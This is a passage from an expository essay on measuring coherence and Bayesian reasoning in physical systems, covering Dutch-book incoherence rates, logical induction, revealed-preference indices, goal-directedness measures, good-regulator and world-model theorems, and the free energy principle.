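| Most the incoherent person could lose | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Most the opponent could lose | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The choice between these rates can change which of two people counts as more incoherent, because the rates don't differ only by a constant factor. Suppose Ann has credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A and is otherwise coherent, while Ben makes the same mistake about each of two unrelated questions. If we use face values and add the sizes, Ben loses 40 cents on bets worth $4, so his rate is 0.1, the same as Ann's. If we divide by the largest bet instead, his rate is 0.4 and hers is 0.2. Adding the sizes is suitable for finding a system's worst inconsistency, but it doesn't reflect how many inconsistencies the system has.

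Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, give an example with three possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. One person has credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both sets add up to 1.5, so an opponent who sells each person a $1 ticket on every outcome is sure to gain 50 cents from each. The two people differ if incoherence is measured by the highest guaranteed profit the opponent can make relative to their own money at risk. Against the first person, the opponent risks $1.50 to gain 50 cents, a rate of 1/3. Against the second, the opponent does better to sell tickets on only the first two outcomes, which puts 70 cents at risk for a certain gain of at least 30 cents. That rate is 3/7, so the second person counts as more incoherent.

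Another option is to limit every stake to $1 and measure the largest sure loss, which is 20 cents for credences of 0.6 and 0.6. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger proved in 2015 that this loss equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. In this example the total is 0.2, whether we lower both credences to 0.5 or just one of them to 0.4.

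So under this measure there can be several nearest sets of coherent beliefs. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which there is only one, using measures such as a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence for yes-or-no events. With that divergence, the nearest coherent pair to the credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.5 and 0.5, about 0.06 bits away.

### Incoherence over time

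The clipped counter is perfectly coherent on all of these measures. When it assigns 0.80 to the heads coin, it assigns 0.20 to the tails coin, which add up to 1. Its mistakes are in how it changes its beliefs, so we need a measure that covers updating.

De Bona and Staffel work through such a case in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021). Someone gives B a probability of 0.8 and "A and B" a probability of 0.4. If they learn B, Bayes' rule requires them to give A a probability of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, but they plan to give it 0.4. An opponent who knows the plan charges them 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true, and 8 cents for a ticket that pays 40 cents if B is false. If B is false, they get back 40 of the 48 cents they paid and lose 8. If B is true, the opponent offers them 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, which they now consider a fair price. Anything they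 owe on this ticket is covered by the payout from their first ticket, so they again lose 8 cents.

In general, the loss on a $1 ticket is the probability of the evidence multiplied by the error in the posterior, here 0.8 × 0.1. So even a large error costs little if it occurs only after very unlikely evidence.

For example, when the clipped counter is at 3, it assigns probability 8/9 to the heads coin and 17/27, or about 0.63, to the next flip being a head. A head should raise the probability of the heads coin from 0.889 to 0.941, but the counter stays at 3. The sure loss is 0.63 × 0.052, or about 3.3 cents on a $1 ticket. Between its limits, the counter updates correctly and loses nothing.

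*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) derives a similar measure in a different way. A coherent reasoner's current belief always equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after the next observation. When the clipped counter is at 3, its belief is 0.889, but the average of its possible next beliefs is 0.856, a gap of 0.033. If D is this gap (or the total variation distance when there are more than two possibilities), an opponent can inflict a sure loss of at most D/(1 + D) of the reasoner's wealth, which is about 3.2% for the counter.

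An experimenter can measure the gap without knowing what is true, which is a practical advantage of this approach. But for the same reason, a small gap doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate. A counter stuck at 0.5 forever has no gap, because we can read it as coherently believing that the flips are uninformative.

### Whether it is better to be nearly coherent

These measures are much more interesting if imperfect coherence has value. The philosopher Julia Staffel has argued that it does, because credences closer to coherence are better at guiding action and representing the world. As *Settling the Unsettled* summarises her case, people with less incoherent credences are exposed to smaller losses from Dutch books, and some ways of becoming more coherent are guaranteed to make credences more accurate.

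Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A illustrate the second point. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). If A is true, the score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and it is the same if A is false. Lowering both credences to 0.55 gives 0.505 in either case, and lowering both to 0.5 gives 0.5. Lower scores are better, so each step towards the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy whether or not A is true.

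However, this guarantee doesn't cover every reduction in incoherence. Credences of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in not-A are coherent, but if A is true their score is 1.62, more than three times as bad. Reducing incoherence therefore improves accuracy if the system corrects its inconsistency and keeps the rest of its opinions, but the more coherent of two unrelated systems can be the less accurate one.

Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, accepts the argument from Dutch books but objects to using the measures to judge how rational people are. He describes two people with incoherent credences about a coin's bias, the first more coherent than the second. They toss the coin once and both update by a version of Bayes' rule that preserves their original incoherence. The first person remains more coherent if the coin lands heads, but becomes less coherent than the second if it lands tails. Both updated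 diligently, so which of them counts as more rational depends on how the coin happened to land.

De Bona and Staffel reply by changing the updating rule. Bayes' rule isn't defined for incoherent starting credences, so they propose that people plan their updates to add as little incoherence as possible. This is ordinary Bayesian updating for coherent people, and it gives incoherent people coherent credences after the evidence arrives, so Babic's reversal doesn't occur. The reply seems adequate for advice about rationality, but a biologist who measures a real cell can't choose the cell's updating rule, and might well find that the ranking of two cells depends on what the cells have recently sensed.

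In *Accuracy and Coherence*, an article on the website of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, David Thorstad argues that after a certain point, changes in thinking that make judgements more accurate often make them less coherent. If he is right, evolution might favour some departures from coherence, and a very coherent animal might make worse predictions than a less coherent one.

### Opponents with limited computing power

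*Bounded Rationality* gives the example of someone offering you £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic you already know, so a coherent reasoner would be certain of it. If your credence in "181 × 457 = 82,717" is only 0.7, anyone who has done the multiplication can win 30 cents from you on a $1 bet. All physical reasoners, including very good ones, are incoherent in this way.

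Leonard Savage asked how to represent someone's uncertainty so that they can learn just by thinking or calculating. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using rates of incoherence as a guide to such uncertainty. Another approach is to limit the computing power of the opponents who try to exploit a reasoner. It counts against a reasoner if a simple opponent could exploit it, but it is not a serious criticism if only an opponent with unlimited computing power could.

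Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) developed this idea in *Logical Induction*. They describe a reasoner as a market that sets a price between 0 and 1 each day for every mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, so the price acts as a probability. Meanwhile, a separate process keeps producing proofs. A trader is a rule for buying and selling shares, and the rule can depend on the prices so far. After n days, its net worth in a possible world W is

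$$\sum_{i \le n} \sum_{\varphi} T_i(\varphi)\,\big(W(\varphi) - P_i(\varphi)\big)$$

Here Tᵢ(φ) is the number of shares in φ that the trader buys on day i (negative if it sells), Pᵢ(φ) is the price, and W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in world W and 0 if not. W must be consistent with what the proof process has produced by day n. The trader exploits the market if there is a fixed limit to how far its net worth can fall but no limit to how far it can rise. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

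Suppose the market prices both φ and not-φ at 0.6 every day. A trader who sells one share of each every day collects $1.20 and eventually owes $1 for each pair, so the trader's profit grows by 20 cents a day forever. That trader exploits the market, so a market that satisfies the criterion can't make this mistake indefinitely.

The criterion implies that the price of each sentence converges and that the limiting prices are coherent probabilities. If an efficient algorithm can generate a list of provable statements, the market eventually assigns high probabilities to them as they come up, even if their proofs take much longer to find. If some digits of π are so hard to calculate that they look random to every efficient trader, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 0.1.

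Almost all of these guarantees are about the limit and don't constrain the prices on any particular day. A market that satisfies the criterion would still satisfy it if we replaced its prices for the first million days with nonsense. The trader in the example could make $200,000 from the nonsense, but that is a finite amount. The criterion also doesn't specify how quickly the prices improve. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can satisfy the criterion, but their algorithm is far too slow to use.

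Every observation of a bacterium or brain covers a finite time, so no observation could show whether it satisfies the criterion. To get a usable measure, an experimenter would have to fix a list of betting rules and a number of trials. For example, they could translate an animal's behaviour into odds and calculate how much each of a thousand simple rules would have won against those odds over ten thousand trials. The result would depend on which rules were on the list.

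### Consistency of choices

Economists have measures for choices that don't require access to beliefs. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, economists say the buyer has revealed a preference for the first. An economist can then check a series of purchases for contradictory preferences.

Let p^t be the prices on occasion t and x^t the bundle that the buyer chose. The buyer directly reveals a preference for x^t over another bundle x if

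$$p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x$$

which means that x cost no more than they actually spent. The condition that economists test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, concerns chains of these comparisons. If a chain leads from x to y, the buyer must never choose y when x was strictly cheaper.

In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that, if the buyer always prefers to have more, a finite set of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if some utility function explains all of them. (The condition's name and the theorem's modern statement came later.) The theorem needs the assumption that more is better because, without it, a utility function that gives every bundle the same value would explain any set of purchases, much as Shah's construction explains any set of twitches. Afriat's theorem also shows that if any such function fits, a continuous one with diminishing returns fits too.

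Suppose that there are two goods, and a buyer makes these two purchases:

| | Prices | Bundle chosen | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion | 1 and 2 | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| Second occasion | 2 and 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

On each occasion, the bundle the buyer chose the other time would have cost less. No utility function that increases with both goods can explain this. The buyer also bought more of each good when it was expensive, the opposite of what we'd expect.

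Afriat later proposed a measure of how serious such a violation is, now known as the critical cost efficiency index. We count the buyer as revealing a preference for x^t over x only if x was cheaper by some margin:

$$e \, p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x$$

The index is the largest e between 0 and 1 for which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, they disappear when 10e is at most 8, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, the choices make sense if we allow that the buyer might waste up to 20% of their budget. A perfectly consistent buyer has an index of 1.

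Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed a different measure, the money-pump index. A trader with access to both sets of prices could buy each bundle where it costs 8 and sell it to our buyer where it costs 10, for a total profit of 4. The buyer spends 20 altogether, so the index is 4/20 = 0.2. Echenique and colleagues applied the measure to records of households' food purchases and found many violations, but most were small.

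The two measures agree here because both choices are equally wasteful, but they can differ a lot, since the efficiency index measures the smallest allowance that would remove the contradiction and the money-pump index measures the loss around the whole cycle. Suppose the other bundle had cost 9.90 instead of 8 at the second set of prices. Ignoring a difference of 1% would then be enough to remove the contradiction, so the efficiency index would be 0.99, which looks almost perfect. The money-pump index would be (2 + 0.10)/20, or about 0.1, because the buyer still wasted 2 on the first occasion.

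These tests can also be very easy to pass. Suppose a buyer spends the whole 10 on each occasion but chooses a random point on the budget line. The purchases contradict each other only if the first bundle contains more than 3⅓ units of the second good and the second bundle contains more than 3⅓ units of the first. Each of these has a probability of 1/3, so the random buyer fails only one time in nine and otherwise gets a perfect index of 1. If income had doubled between the two occasions while prices stayed the same, no pair of choices that used the whole budget could have failed.

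Bronars (1987) suggested calculating how often random choices would fail the test for utility maximisation, and interpreting real results in that light. A score of 0.95 is impressive if random choosers facing the same budgets typically score 0.6, but not if they typically score 0.97. The test is harder to pass by luck when there are more choices and the budgets cross more often.

Even a demanding test of this kind can show only that some utility function over bundles fits the buyer's choices. It doesn't involve probabilities, so it can't show that the buyer maximises *expected* utility. A buyer can also pass it without calculating anything. *Bounded Rationality* mentions that someone can catch a ball by moving so that their angle to the ball stays within a certain range, without working out where it will land. A test of the catcher's choices might give a nearly perfect score, but that wouldn't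 be evidence of a calculation inside their head.

### Comparing an agent description with a rival

A high score for consistency can still leave a simpler explanation standing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) deal with this directly in *Agents and Devices*. Their test compares two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal, together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the actions that best achieve it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

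$$P(\text{agent} \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(b \mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent}) + P(b \mid \text{device})\,P(\text{device})}$$

Here b is the observed behaviour. To calculate P(b | agent), the algorithm works out how an agent with each possible goal would act, finds how probable b is for each goal, and averages the results using a prior over goals. It does the same for devices, using a prior over rules.

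As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent might want to reach any one of 20 squares on a grid, and a device might keep moving in any one of four directions. Both follow their rule 90% of the time and otherwise make one of the other three possible moves at random. An object moves eight squares due east and reaches one of the 20 squares. One goal and one direction predict this path equally well, but each goal had a prior of 1/20 and each direction had a prior of 1/4, so the odds are about 5 to 1 that the object is a device.

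Suppose instead that walls force the object to leave its straight line twice to reach the square, and it makes both moves. Each move has a probability of 0.9 for the agent and 0.033 for the device, so each multiplies the odds that the object is an agent by 27. After both, the odds are about 146 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues illustrated their test with the paths of an object in a small grid world. The test fits Dennett's view better than a pass-or-fail definition does, because it measures how much the intentional stance helps compared with a mechanical description. However, the test's outcome depends on which agents and devices are listed as candidates. If we added a device that follows walls, it might predict the detour as well as the agent does. The result by McGregor and colleagues implies that, for any deterministic device, a long enough list of agents would include one that fits it perfectly,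 and only the priors could then favour the device. The algorithm also has to work out good behaviour for every goal on the list, which is easy on a small grid but very hard when the system is a real animal.

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the agent description with random guessing instead. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts with a utility function U. For each level of expected utility, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This produces a range of behaviours, from completely random to optimal. They then find the one that best predicts what the system actually does, and score how much better it predicts than a uniform guess:

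$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{1/|A|}\right]$$

Here π is the system's behaviour, π′ ranges over the behaviours just described, and |A| is the number of available actions in each situation s.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse can see the cheese and always goes to it, the score is 1 bit per choice (using base-2 logarithms). If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the score is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. If it moves at random, the score is zero. A mouse that always goes left also scores zero for cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time, but it scores 1 bit for the goal of being on the left.

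When the utility function is known, the algorithm only has to find the right level of randomness. When it is unknown, the algorithm searches for the highest-scoring utility function in a class, such as those that a small neural network can represent. In small grid-world experiments, the score fell as MacDermott and colleagues made the behaviour more random. The score was also lower on easier tasks, because random behaviour succeeds more often on them.

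The measure has some sensible properties. Changing the unit or zero point of the utility function doesn't change the score, and a system that can't affect a quantity scores zero for it. But if the class of utility functions is unrestricted, it includes Shah's construction, so every deterministic system gets the maximum score. Scores also grow with the number of decisions and options, which makes it hard to compare a bacterium that either swims on or turns with an animal that has hundreds of possible movements.

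A thermostat shows how the two approaches differ. If it always switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, it gets the maximum score on the first measure for the goal of a comfortable room, because the comparison is with a uniform guess, which is very easy to beat. The agents-and-devices test would also include the rule "heat when the temperature is below 20°C", which predicts the thermostat's behaviour just as well. A system that counts as goal-directed on the first measure may therefore still be acting by reflex.

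Both measures use behaviour alone, so they give the same result for Alexander's blue-minimising robot and Wei Dai's version, which plans. Both also depend on which situations the experimenter includes. Alexander's robot would score well for the goal of removing blue objects only if the tests included no holograms.

McGregor and colleagues mention a kind of evidence that their framework leaves out, the pattern of a system's delays and errors. To explain that pattern, we would need to know the form in which the system stores information. Someone may believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without having worked out that the square of that number is 49, although both beliefs describe the same jar. The clipped counter's average error of 0.41 bits, for example, could come from many different faults, but a counter that is exact up to a count of 3 and ignores every further head almost certainly has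 a limit of 3.

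## Whether good performance forces a system to contain a model of the world

Wentworth expects cells, brains and trained networks to be approximately Bayesian even before anyone has measured them, because evolution or training selected them for success. In his interview with AXRP, he uses the name "selection theorems" for results about the general properties of systems that come out of such a process. His argument has three premises:

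- Selection favours systems that succeed at some task, such as finding food.
- The best way to succeed at that task is to act on Bayesian posteriors.
- A system that performs almost as well as possible must have almost correct beliefs.

### Selection against cyclic reflexes

The blog post *Agency and Coherence* describes how selection could produce orderly behaviour without planning. In its example, replicators have random reflexes that each turn one situation into another. Some replicators waste effort by turning A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Others never return to an earlier situation, and they leave more copies if their reflexes lead to a situation that improves fitness.

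For example, suppose there is food in situation D but not in A, B or C, and a replicator has one reflex for each of A, B and C, which moves it to one of the other three situations. Of the 27 possible sets of reflexes, 11 contain a cycle, so the replicator may never eat, depending on where it starts. The other 16 always lead to food eventually. For each of these 16, we can rank the situations so that every reflex moves the replicator up the ranking, so some utility function over situations fits its behaviour.

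Selection produces little beyond this ranking. A surviving replicator is still a list of three reflexes, with no probabilities and no model of where food is. Selection removes only the cycles that replicators actually fall into. The post suggests that the pressure towards coherence grows once some agents are coherent, because they will actively exploit the others. This is a version of the force that Grace describes.

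Coherence can also have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. A commenter imagines a race between an agent that takes one unit of time per step and a rival that takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of steps. Even if a single mistake loses the race, the rival wins more often than not over distances of up to 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁸ is just over a half. If a mistake only wasted one step, the two would tie on average at any distance. So even perfect selection can favour a slightly incoherent system.

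### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that a successful regulator has to model whatever it regulates. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, and hoped this would give neurophysiology a theoretical basis. According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations. But they proved a much weaker result than the title states.

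In their setup, a system is in some state S, a regulator produces a response R, and together these determine an outcome Z. The regulator's job is to keep the outcome as constant as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

A regulator is optimal if it minimises this entropy. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's state, R = h(S).

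To see why, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes causes outcome 1 and sometimes outcome 2. If it instead always caused whichever is more common overall, the outcomes would be less evenly spread, which would lower the entropy. (Two outcomes with probabilities of 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 60–40 split has 0.97 bits.) An optimal regulator therefore never mixes outcomes in the same state. It might still alternate randomly between two responses that have the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. Without this randomness, each state has exactly one response.

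In the theorem, "model" means only this function h. If a building's control system heats on cold days, cools on hot days and does nothing on mild ones, its response is a function of the weather, so it counts as a model of the weather. But h can also be constant, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. If a building is so well insulated that it stays at 20°C on its own, a control system that never does anything is optimal and also counts as a model. So does one that always lets the building freeze to the same temperature.

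The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so it doesn't have to infer anything. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the result correct but trivial. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth says the original paper's title and summary are perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper.

### Storing information before the task is clear

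Wentworth tries to repair the theorem by having the regulator observe data X instead of the state S, and maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The best response to X then depends only on the posterior P(S | X). A regulator without needless variation therefore responds in the same way to any two values of X that give the same posterior.

Such a regulator is equivalent in behaviour to one that calculates the posterior and then throws away the data, but it may produce the same responses by reflex.

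To show that the posterior is inside the regulator, Wentworth adds a second round of data. The regulator sees X, stores some information M, and then sees Y, which determines the task it faces. It has to choose its response using only M and Y. He proves that M corresponds one-to-one with the posterior under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It has to keep information from the first round until it decides.
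- It stores as little information as it can while still deciding optimally, for example because storage is costly.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has different best responses.

The sugar-seeking cell illustrates the last two conditions. Suppose it gets five readings from a sensor that is right 60% of the time, and the sugar's direction stays fixed. The 32 possible sequences of readings give only six different probabilities of "up" (0.12, 0.23, 0.40, 0.60, 0.77 and 0.88). If the cell only has to pick the likelier direction, it can store a single bit and discard the rest.

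But suppose the cell finds out only after the readings how confident it must be before swimming on, perhaps because this depends on its energy reserves. If the threshold could be 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8, an optimal cell has to distinguish all six probabilities, because a threshold lies between each neighbouring pair. The storage condition stops it from also remembering the order of the readings.

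This improves on the original theorem because it is about the system's memory and not only its responses. However, the memory could use any code for the six cases. As with the tally, a biologist couldn't tell from the memory alone whether the cell treats its sensor as 60% or 90% reliable, and would have to see how the cell uses that memory. With a threshold of 0.8, a cell that correctly treats its sensor as 60% reliable swims on only after five "more" readings, while one that treats it as 90% reliable swims on after three "more" and two "less".

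The proof also requires exactly optimal decisions and no wasted memory. A cell that confuses the two highest probabilities makes mistakes only when the threshold is 0.8, so it might still survive. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) relaxes a different assumption by letting the outcome depend on chance as well as on the state and the response.

### Performing well when the environment changes

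Real systems are never exactly optimal, so the selection argument needs its third premise, that nearly optimal performance implies nearly correct beliefs. That premise is false for a single task. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best bet on every flip is heads, and someone will make that bet whether they think the probability is 51% or 99%. We have to vary the task to find out what they believe.

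Richens and Everitt (2024) vary the environment in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Before it decides, someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing the value of a variable, and tells the agent about the intervention. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest expected utility possible.

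Richens and Everitt prove that, if the agent's regret is at most δ after every intervention of this kind, one can use its decisions to recover an approximate causal model. The model contains the variables that affect the utility, which of them influence which, and the probabilities involved. It is exact when δ is zero. When δ is small but not zero, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the model may miss weak causal links.

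Suppose someone earns $1 for correctly guessing whether a lamp in another room is on. If nobody touches the lamp, it is on 80% of the time. An experimenter announces that they will leave the lamp alone with probability q and otherwise switch it off. The lamp is then on with probability 0.8q, so a perfect guesser says "on" only when q is above 0.625. An observer who sees the guesser change their answer at q = 0.625 can calculate that the untouched lamp is on with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

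If the guesser's regret can be as high as 5 cents, they might change their answer anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.76 to 0.84. With regret of up to 10 cents, the range of possible estimates is about twice as wide, from 0.73 to 0.89.

The agent's decisions also contain information about causes. Someone who predicts rain from a barometer will do badly if another person forces the needle down, unless the forecaster knows that the needle doesn't cause the rain. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

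The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to perform well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including variables it can't observe. Its decision also can't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, though Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this restriction. The theorem excludes some finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average.

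A bacterium's ancestors faced only a limited range of changes, so there was no selection pressure to cope with all the others. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

### Pursuing many different goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current state and can reach any state from any other. A world-model here is an estimate of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

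The agent receives a goal, such as visiting certain states in a certain order. The number of steps in the goal is its depth. If the agent achieves every goal of depth up to n at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, its responses determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a jammed door 70% of the time, and the door then swings shut again. The robot's goal is either to press a red button and then open the door more than k times in ten pushes, or to press a green button and then open it at most k times. The button it presses shows which outcome it is pursuing. A perfect robot presses red when k is 6 or less and green when k is 7 or more. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability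 that a push opens the door.

Ten pushes correspond to a goal of depth 21. If the robot is perfect, the formula limits the error at that depth to at most 0.14. With a hundred pushes, or depth 201, the limit falls to 0.05. At depth 201, a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one has the same limit as the perfect robot at depth 21. So even a fairly incompetent agent must encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals.

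Rare events are an exception. If a push opens the door only 1% of the time, a perfect robot bets on "at most k" openings in ten pushes whatever k is, so the estimated probability is zero.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

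They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have a world-model. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Similarly, a thermostat switches the heating on whenever the room is colder than the dial setting, whether the room warms by half a degree a minute or by two, so nobody could work out the rate from its behaviour. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most narrow reflexes, or probably a bacterium that only moves towards sugar.

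The theorem's biggest limitation for the question of whether physical systems are Bayesian is that it assumes the agent can see its whole environment. The agent has no hidden state to infer, so the theorem doesn't show that it updates beliefs about one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what an agent would have to learn if it could see only part of its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) looks for selection theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

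### Thermostats and doorstops

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, by Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci, covers thermostats and agents that see only part of their surroundings, and it doesn't require optimal behaviour. The observer chooses a "good set" of pairs (x, y), where x is the agent's state and y is the environment's. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset R that the pair never leaves once it starts there.

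The observer then reads the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states

$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

These beliefs consist only of a list of what is possible, without probabilities. The theorem is that they always update consistently, meaning that after each action and observation, the new list includes every possibility that the old list and the observation leave open. It may also include others, because the agent may forget things.

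For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per minute when its heater is on and cools at the same rate when the heater is off. After each minute, a thermostat turns the heater on if the room is at 19°C or below, and off if it is at 20°C or above. If the good temperatures are 18°C to 21°C, one choice of R gives a consistent reading in which the thermostat believes that the room is at 18°C or 19°C when the heater is on, and at 20°C or 21°C when it is off. A smaller R, containing only "on at 19°C" and "off at 20°C", gives another consistent reading, in which the thermostat is certain of the temperature.

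A doorstop also passes. It has only one state, so it always "believes" that the door is in one of the good positions. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

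Their theorem applies only to systems without randomness, and they say it isn't obvious how to extend it to random ones. Also, if every successful regulator has a model in this sense, learning that a bacterium has one tells us only that it regulates successfully.

### Recovering a model and computing with one

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues is about models in this implicit sense. They state that it shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

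Suppose a machine has a huge table of the right action for every goal and every history, and acts by looking up the current entry. The procedure for recovering a world-model would work on this machine, because the procedure uses only the machine's responses. But no part of the machine predicts anything. Someone may have used a model to fill in the table, and the information is still in the table, but the machine doesn't compute with it.

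Such tables quickly become too large to build. With 20 states, there are about 10¹³ possible sequences of ten states to visit, and the table would need entries for each. A small system that can pursue all these sequences needs something more compact, and a model combined with a planning method is an obvious candidate. This makes a mechanism claim more plausible for a flexible animal than for a thermostat, but doesn't prove it, because other compact programs might do equally well.

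Researchers can look for the model directly by altering the part of the system that seems to hold it, as in the proposed test of the cell's tally. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because assuming that an agent responds sensibly to such changes is close to assuming that it has a causal model. This is a fair objection to using the assumption in a proof, but it is less of a problem for an experiment. A biologist who alters a cell's tally doesn't have to assume anything about the response, and the cell may carry on as before.

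## The claim that everything that persists performs inference

The free energy principle is much more general than the results on selection, which apply only to systems that do well at some task. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues introduced the principle in 2006 as an account of perception in the brain, and later extended it to physical systems in general. In the version given in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020), any "thing" that reaches a certain kind of steady state "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". According to *Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics* (Sakthivadivel, 2022), the principle covers essentially any stable physical structure that isn't completely isolated from its surroundings. If this is right, bacteria and rocks both count as Bayesian simply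 because they persist.

### Blankets, steady states and free energy

The principle divides the world into external states η, internal states μ and blanket states b, which lie between them. The blanket states form a Markov blanket if they screen the inside off from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning the internal state tells you nothing more about the external state:

$$p(\eta, \mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\, p(\mu \mid b)$$

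The usual example of a blanket is a cell membrane, but much simpler things have blankets too. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) gives a numerical example that, apart from the sign of one variable, also describes three weights in a row on a track between two walls. Four identical springs connect each weight to its neighbours and the end weights to the walls, and heat constantly jostles the weights. Let the left weight be the outside, the middle weight the blanket and the right weight the inside. The left and right weights tend to move the same way because the middle one pulls on both. But if we already know the middle weight's position, learning the right weight's position doesn't help us estimate the left weight's.

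The principle also assumes a steady state, in which the arrangement keeps changing but the probability of each arrangement stays the same. The jostled weights are in a steady state, but a burning candle isn't.

Da Costa and colleagues work out the case where these probabilities follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. The expected external and internal states are then both linear functions of the blanket state:

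$$\hat\eta(b) = \Sigma_{\eta b}\,\Sigma_b^{-1}\, b, \qquad \hat\mu(b) = \Sigma_{\mu b}\,\Sigma_b^{-1}\, b$$

Here Σ_b is the variance of the blanket state, and Σ_ηb and Σ_μb are its covariances with the outside and the inside. For the weights, both functions halve b, so if the middle weight is 2 mm to the right of its resting place, each neighbour is on average 1 mm to the right of its own.

If we can invert the second equation, we can recover b from the expected internal state and substitute it into the first:

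$$\hat\eta = \sigma(\hat\mu) = \Sigma_{\eta b}\,\Sigma_{\mu b}^{-1}\,\hat\mu$$

Da Costa and colleagues call σ the synchronisation map. For the weights, the map leaves the number unchanged, so an expected 1 mm on the right corresponds to an expected 1 mm on the left. The map exists whenever any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. It would not exist for a blanket of two sensors if the inside responded only to their sum and the outside was related only to their difference.

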